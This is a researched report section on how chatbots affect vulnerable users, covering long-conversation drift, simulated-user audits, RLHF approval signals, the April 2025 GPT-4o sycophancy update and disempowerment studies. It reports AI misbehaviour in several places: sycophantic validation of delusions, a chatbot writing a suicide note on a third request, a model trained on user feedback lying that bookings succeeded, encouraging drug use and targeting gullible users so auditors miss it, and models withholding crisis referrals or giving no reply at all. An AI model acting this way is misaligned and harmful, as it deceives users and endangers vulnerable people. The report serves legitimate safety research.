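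Longer conversation histories made the replies worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Part of the effect seems to come from length itself. After adjusting for how often the chatbot had already shown a behaviour, Moore and colleagues found that 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or other relationship-affirming behaviour by about 6. They found no clear effect on sycophancy.

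Stored notes can have a similar effect across conversations. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), GPT-5.6 compared two poems, the weaker of which was the user's. Notes about empathy from earlier interactions raised its preference for the user's poem from 0.65 to 0.93. Judging poems is very different from responding to a delusion, but the result fits the earlier finding that memory can increase sycophancy.

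Some models resist this much better than others. Luke Nicholls and colleagues wrote messages for a simulated user whose curiosity about whether the world is a simulation grows into a delusion. They tested five models with none, some or all of the earlier conversation. Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* reports that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro had high-risk profiles, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did not. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 went along with a simulated user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41–61% for four open models. Developers can therefore reduce the risk from a long conversation history.

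### Simulated conversations with vulnerable users

Replaying old chats can't show how a conversation would have continued after a better reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SIM-VAIL, a test in which a language model plays the user. The test combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or relying on the chatbot emotionally, to create 30 characters. Each character had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots. Another model rated how concerning the chatbots' replies were, from 1 to 10.

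On average, replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, especially with the characters who had mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some escalated gradually, some escalated after the first turn and stayed bad, and in others the chatbot recovered. Psychologically healthy characters with the same six aims received much less concerning replies.

Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that the danger often comes from behaviour that would be supportive in other circumstances. Warmth may comfort most users but make someone with a fear of abandonment more dependent. A reviewer who saw only one reply might find nothing wrong with it.

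The rise over turns is partly due to the test itself, because the simulated users were told to provoke a failure and could keep pushing until they succeeded. A second experiment provides better evidence that one bad reply leads to others. The researchers took the first reply rated 7 or higher in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer one, and continued both the original and the edited conversation. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the edited conversation, and a difference remained over five further turns. This supports the finding from real logs that a chatbot's earlier messages influence its later ones. It also suggests that catching the first bad reply could prevent some of the later ones.

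The newest models tested in SIM-VAIL date from 2025, so Transluce's August 2026 evaluation is a better guide to recent models. It covered 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and scored the models' replies for 14 behaviours it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

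Transluce reports that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users connect with other people.

Chatbots did worse when a user's distress was implicit in a practical request. Many would still help with fiction about suicide or with farewell notes, even when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), single replies increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour, such as urging the user to seek support while supplying the text they asked for. A tracker that checked only for mention of a helpline would record such a reply as safe.

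Transluce also found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the versions offered to developers, apart from their banners directing users to help. This makes it less likely that tests such as SIM-VAIL, which use the developer versions, greatly overstate the risk.

Even a realistic simulated conversation leaves out most of what happens over months of use. A real user might chat with the model, perhaps sleep badly, argue with someone at work, and come back two days later. The model may then have a note about the first conversation, but SIM-VAIL and DelusionEval did not test memory across conversations. Neither kind of test measures whether a person gets worse, because a simulated user has no health to measure and its response to validation depends on its instructions and training. If the designers assume that flattery strengthens delusions, their simulated users may behave accordingly.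 *SimAI* (2026), which simulated prolonged conversations with 42 vulnerable users, states that researchers still need to check whether such findings hold for real users.

### What a tracker could have seen in Sophie Rottenberg's chats

Sophie Rottenberg confided in a ChatGPT therapist called Harry for months before her death in February 2025. In the autumn of 2024, she was looking for work and told her parents that she was anxious and sleeping badly. By Thanksgiving, she was using the word depression. She moved in with her parents, who helped her find a therapist and see doctors. They knew she was struggling, but according to her mother, Laura Reiley, she had not revealed "the magnitude of what was going on" to anyone, NPR reports.

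One user mostly asked ChatGPT for ordinary things, such as recipes or help with her CV. She had also set it up as a therapist with a prompt she found on Reddit, and she repeatedly asked it about her mental health, sleep and medication. When she told it that she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her for sharing this and recommended professional help, a safety plan and a crisis line. It refused twice to write a suicide note, but wrote one when she asked a third time.

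Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's requests but not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first and explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist about them.

A tracker with access to the whole log would have had her own account of her suicidal thoughts, which her therapist and family lacked. It could have connected that account with months of anxiety and poor sleep, and treated each new request for a note as a sign of growing danger. It would not have needed to distinguish an 11 from a 13 on the PHQ-9. OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced more than a year after her death, are meant to connect conversations in this way.

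The tracker would still have lacked a lot of information. It is unclear whether Rottenberg contacted the crisis line or followed the chatbot's other advice. Her parents could see that her mornings started slowly and that she had been on her phone, but not what she was writing. A tracker also could not have predicted whether or when she would act on her suicidal thoughts, since most people who express such thoughts do not die by suicide. The warning signs in the log look clearer now than they would have at the time because readers know the outcome.

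ChatGPT also could not have known what Rottenberg would have done without it. *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that her mother, Reiley, does not believe the chatbot caused her death. But Reiley thinks that without it, more of her daughter's distress would have reached other people, and her daughter might still be alive. She may be right, but Rottenberg may instead have told ChatGPT things she would otherwise have told nobody, and the log would be the same in either case.

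### Whether the decline came first

Much of the evidence in this section has a simpler possible explanation: people who are already in decline turn to chatbots, and their chats record what would have happened anyway. Mehta and colleagues point out that people have long worked radio and television into their delusions without those technologies necessarily causing them. So a delusion about a sentient chatbot is little evidence of what caused it. A better reply from the chatbot might not have helped, because contradicting a delusion often doesn't work.

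One case in the chat-log study counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. The participant apparently did not have this belief at the start, though they may already have been vulnerable or becoming ill. Both explanations can also be true of the same person, whose decline may begin for other reasons and become much worse because a chatbot encourages it.

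Records from before the first chat would help show whether a chatbot contributed to a user's decline. If people who later got worse had already been sleeping less, missing work and withdrawing from friends, their decline began before they used the chatbot. Researchers could then compare them with people who showed the same early signs but did not use a chatbot. If both groups fared equally badly, the chatbot probably made little difference. The comparison would not be conclusive, because people who choose to confide in a chatbot may differ in other ways.

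The randomised release described earlier would provide stronger evidence if the new model validated delusions less. It would largely avoid the ethical problem, since nobody would get a more harmful chatbot than the one they already had. If validation makes people worse, the group given the new model should have fewer severe episodes than the group that kept the old one. If chatbots merely attract people whose mental health is already declining, the two groups should have about the same number, even if the content of their delusions differs.

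If 10 in 10,000 users had a severe episode during the trial with the old model and 5 in 10,000 did with the new one, the provider would need about 47,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to count episodes using a source other than chats, such as hospital records that users had agreed to share. When a chatbot stops agreeing with people, they may stop telling it about their beliefs, which would look like recovery in the chats.

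## Training on approval and its effect on long-term benefit

Newer models go along with delusions much less often than GPT-4o did, so how a chatbot treats someone like Hanna depends partly on how its developer trains it and which version the developer releases. Developers often train models on ratings of single replies and choose which version to release by testing whether users prefer it. Neither the ratings nor the tests show how those users are doing a month later.

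### How ratings become a training signal

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to give useful replies, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to score replies. The language model then writes new replies, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that score highly.

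Preference models usually relate scores to choices with this formula:

share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose Hanna writes that her friends seem tired of her. Reply A tells her they sound unsupportive. Reply B asks whether things look worse because she is sleeping badly. If 60% of raters prefer A, its score will be about 0.41 higher than B's.

Training can turn this modest preference into a near-certainty. Developers commonly reward high scores but penalise the model for drifting too far from how it wrote before. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is:

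odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^(score difference / β)

If β is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to write either reply before training, it will choose A 98% of the time after training, even though 40% of raters preferred B.

The ratings don't reflect what happened to Hanna the next month, because raters gave them before then. A careful rater may try to predict whether a reply will help, but the reply can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings therefore gives a model an incentive to make people too optimistic. If reply A convinces Hanna that she is better off without her friends, she may rate it highly that evening whether or not she is.

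Even if the company later learned Hanna's PHQ-9 score, it would not know which of several hundred replies had affected it. *Position* describes this as a credit-assignment problem and argues that training therefore tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. Suppose one better reply lowers a user's score by 0.02 points, and scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 3 points. The company would need to test each version of the reply on about 350,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two whole models takes far fewer people, because the effects of all their replies add up.

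### Approval and engagement

Training for approval uses people's judgments of a model's replies to change what it writes. This is different from making product decisions to increase engagement, which can happen after training, when a company chooses which version to release or whether to add a feature. There is public evidence that OpenAI has done both.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also said that it tests new models on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences between replies, and usage patterns.

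Much of the evidence on engagement comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which journalists interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The article reports that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. That October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, announced a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company aims to help users thrive and watches whether they return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

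Engagement can also affect which safety features a company builds. After the four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab, safety researchers at OpenAI suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm.

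None of this shows that OpenAI rewarded a model during training for keeping people in the chat. Other developers have explored that approach, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 paper by Irvine and colleagues as an example. But a company can get a similar result without training for it. If it tests five versions of a model and releases the one that users return to most, it selects for whatever made them return, which may be better answers or more flattery. Removing thumbs-up data from training would not prevent this selection.

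### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the effects, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

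The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

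A small calculation shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total reward, the frank reply wins by 0.67 to 0.62. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

OpenAI's standard evaluations gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users who tested the model liked it, and OpenAI released it for that reason even though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI later described that decision as wrong.

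Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the chosen version, called HH internally, had stood out in user tests partly because people were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included GG, the version that OpenAI restored.

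Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

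These changes make another release like HH less likely, but a sycophancy test only measures replies and cannot show whether users are better off. A depression questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which covers two weeks, would not have caught HH in time either, because the model was public for only a few days. Companies therefore need quick tests of behaviour before a release and slower measurements of outcomes after it.

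### What users approve of in real conversations

The best large-scale evidence on approval comes from research on disempowerment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely shows someone's real values, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could have such effects:

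| Type of potential | What it could look like in Hanna's chats |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms that her friends are plotting against her |
| Value judgment distortion | She asks whether she is a bad person and accepts its verdict |
| Action distortion | It writes her messages to her ex-partner, and she sends them unchanged |

The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those where disempowerment was irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts the rate at about 1 in 2,100 for severe value judgment distortion potential and 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion potential. Mild forms appeared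 in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, around 8%.

At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. The exact figure is uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Because severe cases are so rare, even a low rate of false flags could inflate the figure.

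Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a thumbs up more often than average. Training on these ratings could therefore reward disempowering behaviour. But the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

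Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. In these conversations, approval fell below average when users' actions or value judgments appeared distorted, but stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Waiting to collect ratings until people have seen the consequences may therefore correct some ratings, but it won't help if people still hold the false belief.

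Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. Risky subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started giving feedback. Complaints about basic mistakes may also have become rarer as models improved, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the new models alone probably don't explain it.

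A preference model does not necessarily rank replies as users would. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and chose among them using a standard Anthropic preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies by much.

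### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Experiments provide better evidence of what sycophancy does to people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of the cases where the community had judged the poster to be at fault.

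Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault and read either a reply that approved of what they had done or one that disapproved. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot, sending it eight messages. These are the effects of the sycophantic replies, compared with the others:

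| Outcome | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

In the live chat, the sycophantic chatbot lowered participants' willingness to apologise or make amends by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants still rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by ratings or expected return visits would choose the one that made people less willing to make amends.

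About 75% of participants who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on them. A warmer or more machine-like tone made no significant difference to their judgments, so making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would probably not help.

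The study had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise. Apologising was also less clearly the right thing to do in the live chat, because Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and nobody had established who was at fault. Participants answered straight after one conversation, so the study does not show whether they later made up with the other person.

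The experiments are strong evidence that the advice people approve of within a single conversation isn't always good advice. They are weaker evidence about Hanna's five months of conversations. Repeated conversations might strengthen the effect, but her friends could also weaken it by giving her their side of the story between chats.

### Training against a written standard

Developers can also grade replies against written principles instead of asking whether users liked them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy this way. Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. It then used a classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved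 praise, and spoke frankly.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. People also challenged Claude more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people challenged it, compared with 9% where they didn't. Claude often had only the user's side of the story, and users who objected would add more detail from that side.

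Anthropic used these patterns to invent relationship conversations for training. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. To test the result, Anthropic had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other subjects.

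This shows that companies can reduce sycophancy even if users reward it. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because it also changed many other things. The study also measured only what Claude wrote, not what happened to users. A model could stop telling Hanna that her ex-partner was definitely manipulating her and still give her poor advice about the separation. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

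### Rewarding estimated well-being

If approval is a poor measure of benefit, an obvious remedy is to reward the model when the user's well-being improves. A tracker could estimate Hanna's PHQ-9 score from her messages each month, and training could favour whatever behaviour led to lower estimates. But an estimate can fall because Hanna is better or because she writes differently:

| What the chatbot does | Hanna's actual score | Tracker's estimate |
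|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 13 | 13 |
| Helps her sleep better and contact a friend | 11 | 11 |
| Ends each chat by asking for three good things about her day | 13 | 9 |
| Answers complaints briefly and cheerful remarks warmly | 14 | 8 |

In this invented example, training would favour the last behaviour, which leaves Hanna worse off. She would learn that complaining doesn't help and would stop mentioning her sleepless nights. The model would not need to understand the tracker or intend to distort its estimates, because training reinforces whatever behaviour came before a low estimate. Training could therefore make an accurate tracker inaccurate.

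Using Hanna's own questionnaire answers would make cheerful writing less of a problem, but training could then reward the model for driving unhappy users away. Suppose 50 users score 5 and 50 unhappier users score 15, for an average of 10. If the chatbot becomes so unhelpful to the unhappier users that 30 of them leave, the average among the remaining users falls to 7.9, although nobody has improved.

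The hardest case is a chatbot that changes what Hanna wants. Suppose she sees friends four evenings a month, would like eight, and rates her social life 5 out of 10. The chatbot could help her arrange more evenings. It could also persuade her over many conversations that she doesn't need other people. She might then see friends once a month and honestly rate her social life 9. That rating would be accurate, and she might still be pleased a year later.

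Hanna is worse off by the standards she had in January but better off by the ones she has in May. Such a change is not always bad, since a good friend or therapist might help her stop wanting her ex-partner back. How the change came about matters, for example whether she had accurate information and had considered other options, but a satisfaction score does not record that.

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether training could lead a model to manipulate people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to respond to failed bookings by claiming that they had succeeded or by talking the user out of the trip. When users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage drug use and violence.

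One of their tests comes close to the problem of changing what people want. Simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they did it, they enjoyed it at first and gave the model better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to get those better ratings by leaving out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

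In one version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to recognise these users and behave harmfully with them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A company looking at average outcomes, or an auditor testing the model as an ordinary user, could easily miss this.

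Williams and colleagues' remedies were only partly effective. Adding safety examples to training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were designed to reward harm, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Today's models and training methods are also very different. But the study does show that manipulation can emerge without anyone asking for it, and an estimate of users' well-being would give a model another measure to exploit.

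A company could reduce the risk by using well-being measures to compare finished models rather than to reward individual replies. As with progress feedback in psychotherapy, it would also need a separate measure, such as an independent interview, that it did not use to train models or choose which one to release. If the tracker's estimates improved after training but the interview results did not, the company would know something was wrong.

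### Feedback after the outcome

Another approach is to ask people for their opinion after they know the outcome. Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping chatbot. A user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features. The researchers scored the result from −1, if the user bought something that didn't meet the requirement, to 1, if they bought the cheapest suitable product, with 0 for buying nothing.

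When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given before the outcome was known, satisfaction rose while the true score fell. The chatbot learned to claim features that products didn't have. In the alternative method, hindsight simulation, a language model predicted what would happen after the purchase, and the evaluator saw that prediction before rating the chatbot. The simulation didn't rely on the chatbot's claims about the product, so exaggerating didn't raise its ratings.

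Both the users and the evaluators in training were language models, but Liang and colleagues then tested the resulting chatbots with 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

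The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one led to regret nearly three times as often. This clearly demonstrates the problem, but shopping is an unusually easy case because a buyer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. To judge a reply to Hanna in hindsight, a model would have to simulate the following months of her life with and without it, and there is no reliable way to check such a simulation. Someone who still believed what the chatbot had told her also wouldn't correct her rating in hindsight.

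Later work has used real outcomes for other tasks. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model uses only the information available at the time to predict whether an event will happen, and its reward depends on what happens. This method avoids relying on a second model's opinion of the same information, but it depends on forecasting questions eventually having clear answers.

*Learning through Discernment* (November 2026) is about a small model that learns from its users. It recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and ignoring reactions whose meaning is unclear. It also suggests that future systems could learn from actions such as cancelling a booking or returning a purchase, since people may be polite about a service that didn't help them. This approach could work well if Hanna asks for help with a job application and later reports whether she got an interview.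 Her return to the chatbot the next evening would be much harder to interpret.

### When approval is a reasonable guide

Approval ratings still carry some useful information. Users usually give bad ratings to recipes that fail and code that doesn't run, and OpenAI still considers thumbs-down data useful because it usually means that something went wrong. Users also notice some forms of sycophancy. Testers liked HH, but many users complained within days of its release. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the initial appeal of relationship-seeking models faded over a month.

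How well approval tracks benefit also depends on the model. In Liang and colleagues' study, immediate satisfaction was significantly correlated with the true score for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. People could judge an honest assistant fairly well, but their ratings became uninformative once training had taught the assistant to mislead them. A company that finds approval tracks benefit in its current model could therefore weaken that relationship by starting to train on approval.

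People may also have good reasons to let a chatbot decide. Sharma and colleagues stress that deference is not in itself disempowering. Patients defer to doctors, and a driver who relies on GPS instead of the stars loses a skill but still controls where she goes. If Hanna is exhausted and wants someone else to plan her meals, asking her to reflect on her values would annoy her. The high ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential may partly reflect a reasonable wish for a clear answer.

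Companies that override such wishes risk being paternalistic. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less, some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. *Position* proposes an optional mode in which users choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Hanna could then ask for less agreement without imposing it on everyone.

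The user's choice would itself be a form of approval, and she could choose badly if the chatbot had already convinced her that nobody else understands her. Deferring to her is easiest to defend when mistakes do little harm and she can see them. If the chatbot plans a bad dinner, she will know by the end of the meal and can ignore its next suggestion. If it persuades her to send an angry message to her sister, she may find out that this was a mistake only after her sister has stopped calling, and she may blame her sister for it.

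## What an assistant should do when it sees a trend

Suppose a tracker correctly detects in March that Hanna has been getting worse since January. That won't help her unless the chatbot, the company or someone she knows responds well. In psychotherapy, alerts helped more when therapists also received guidance on how to respond, but Hanna has no therapist to alert. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that models are better at recognising distress than at responding to it.

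### Advice at the wrong time

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra et al., 2026) tested whether an assistant's advice suits the stage a person has reached in recovering from a crisis. The study used conversations from 22 people who had donated at least six months of their chats with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A language model condensed each person's history into a storyline for a simulated user. The researchers varied the user's tone and knowledge of health to create 72 versions of each person, and ran nine simulations with each version, for a total of 14,256.

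In each simulation, Qwen 3-8B played a user talking to a larger model, Gemma 4-31B, which had a memory system modelled on those of consumer chatbots. Each simulation had 60 sessions. In two thirds of the simulations, the software inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety after the first 30 sessions. The user never mentioned the crisis again in half of these, and returned to it one to three times in the other half. The remaining third of the simulations had no crisis.

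The researchers worked with three mental health professionals to define four stages: in acute crisis, settling, open to next steps, and rebuilding a routine. Advice is premature if it suits a later stage than the user has reached, unless the user asked for it. An example is recommending a long-term mindfulness course an hour after a panic attack. Advice lags if the user is ready for more and the assistant still offers only immediate relief, such as another breathing exercise.

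The researchers compared advice given after a crisis with advice from matched calm stretches of the same simulated conversation:

| | After a crisis | Calm stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that suited the user's stage | 80.6% | 85.1% |
| Premature advice | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Lagging advice (only users ready for more) | 19.2% | 14.4% |

Premature advice was about three times as common after a crisis, or one extra case in every 20 pieces of advice. It was most common with users whose recovery had stalled. The difference in lagging advice was clear only for anxiety, where the assistant often kept treating the user as if the crisis were still going on. When users brought up the crisis again themselves, premature advice became less common, but lagging advice did not fall significantly.

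The assistant's omissions were a bigger problem than its bad advice. Only 1.8% of the sessions the researchers rated contained advice that clinicians would consider unproductive. But if the user never returned to the crisis, the assistant left out something the clinicians considered necessary in 59% of sessions about suicidal thoughts, 61% of those about self-harm and 83% of those about anxiety. Most often, it failed to follow up or to help plan the next steps. A test only for harmful statements would have passed almost all of these sessions.

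All the simulations derive from 22 people, so the figure of 14,256 overstates their variety. Language models also did the rating, and the study did not measure whether badly timed advice harms anyone. The definition of premature advice is strict because a simulated user moves to the next stage only after two separate messages that show progress. Advice that responds to the first sign of progress may therefore count as premature.

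The results may also differ for other assistants. When Min and colleagues tested one simulated user, Gemma made 13 recommendations with their memory system, while ChatGPT 5.4-mini made 56 with a different one. The researchers warn against concluding that assistants should intervene more by default, because some people don't want to revisit a crisis.

### Recognising a crisis without responding fully

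In October 2026, TIME reported on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026). *DistressBench* tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Each conversation came with a checklist of what a good reply should contain. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for directing the user to help.

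That failure is narrower than the headline suggests. The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete cases and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. If the sample is representative, the models offered no route in about 2% of the crises they recognised. More often, the guidance was too general, or the model mentioned a helpline early and left it out of its final reply.

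The typical model met 94.5% of the weighted criteria for avoiding harmful content and 85.2% for showing compassion, but only 46.0% for calming the situation. Models did no better when the user's situation was more urgent. One deployed model sometimes gave no reply, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

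Better recognition may not solve this, because the models often seem to disagree with the clinicians about what a good reply contains. Rein and colleagues showed models their own replies alongside replies that met a criterion theirs had missed. The models usually preferred their own, even though they could nearly always identify which reply met the criterion once told what it was. When the missed criterion was about directing the user to help, they explicitly defended the omission 39.4% of the time. Longer replies also tended to score higher, so the checklists may score short, well-judged replies too low.

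These conversations had at most five user messages, so they didn't test how an assistant responds to a trend. It is also unclear how much a referral helps. *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, UA.News' account of the TIME article, reports Kelly Zuromski of the non-profit Crisis Text Line as saying that people do contact the service after learning of it from chatbots, but that questions remain about how effective such recommendations are.

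### Six possible responses

If a tracker suggests that Hanna is getting worse, the assistant or its provider could respond in at least six ways, each with its own costs when the tracker is wrong:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed decline | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model's tone | Hanna finds it cold or patronising and doesn't know why | The model keeps agreeing with harmful beliefs | Common within a chat; ChatGPT's safety summaries extend it across chats in rare, high-risk cases |
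| Ask her how she is | Brief annoyance | Nobody corrects the tracker's estimate | Ash had users complete a PHQ-9 at the start; no major general-purpose chatbot seems to ask regularly |
| Show her the record | She worries about a decline that isn't real | She takes a flat line as reassurance | ChatGPT shows a memory summary, but not a mood trend |
| Suggest a person or service | She learns to ignore suggestions | She gets help later or not at all | ChatGPT and Claude, mainly in a crisis |
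| Alert a chosen contact | Loss of privacy, and possibly a strained friendship | A friend who could have helped never finds out | ChatGPT, for serious risk of self-harm |
| Use the data only in aggregate | The company may reject a good model | A harmful model stays in use | OpenAI and Anthropic, in research on groups |

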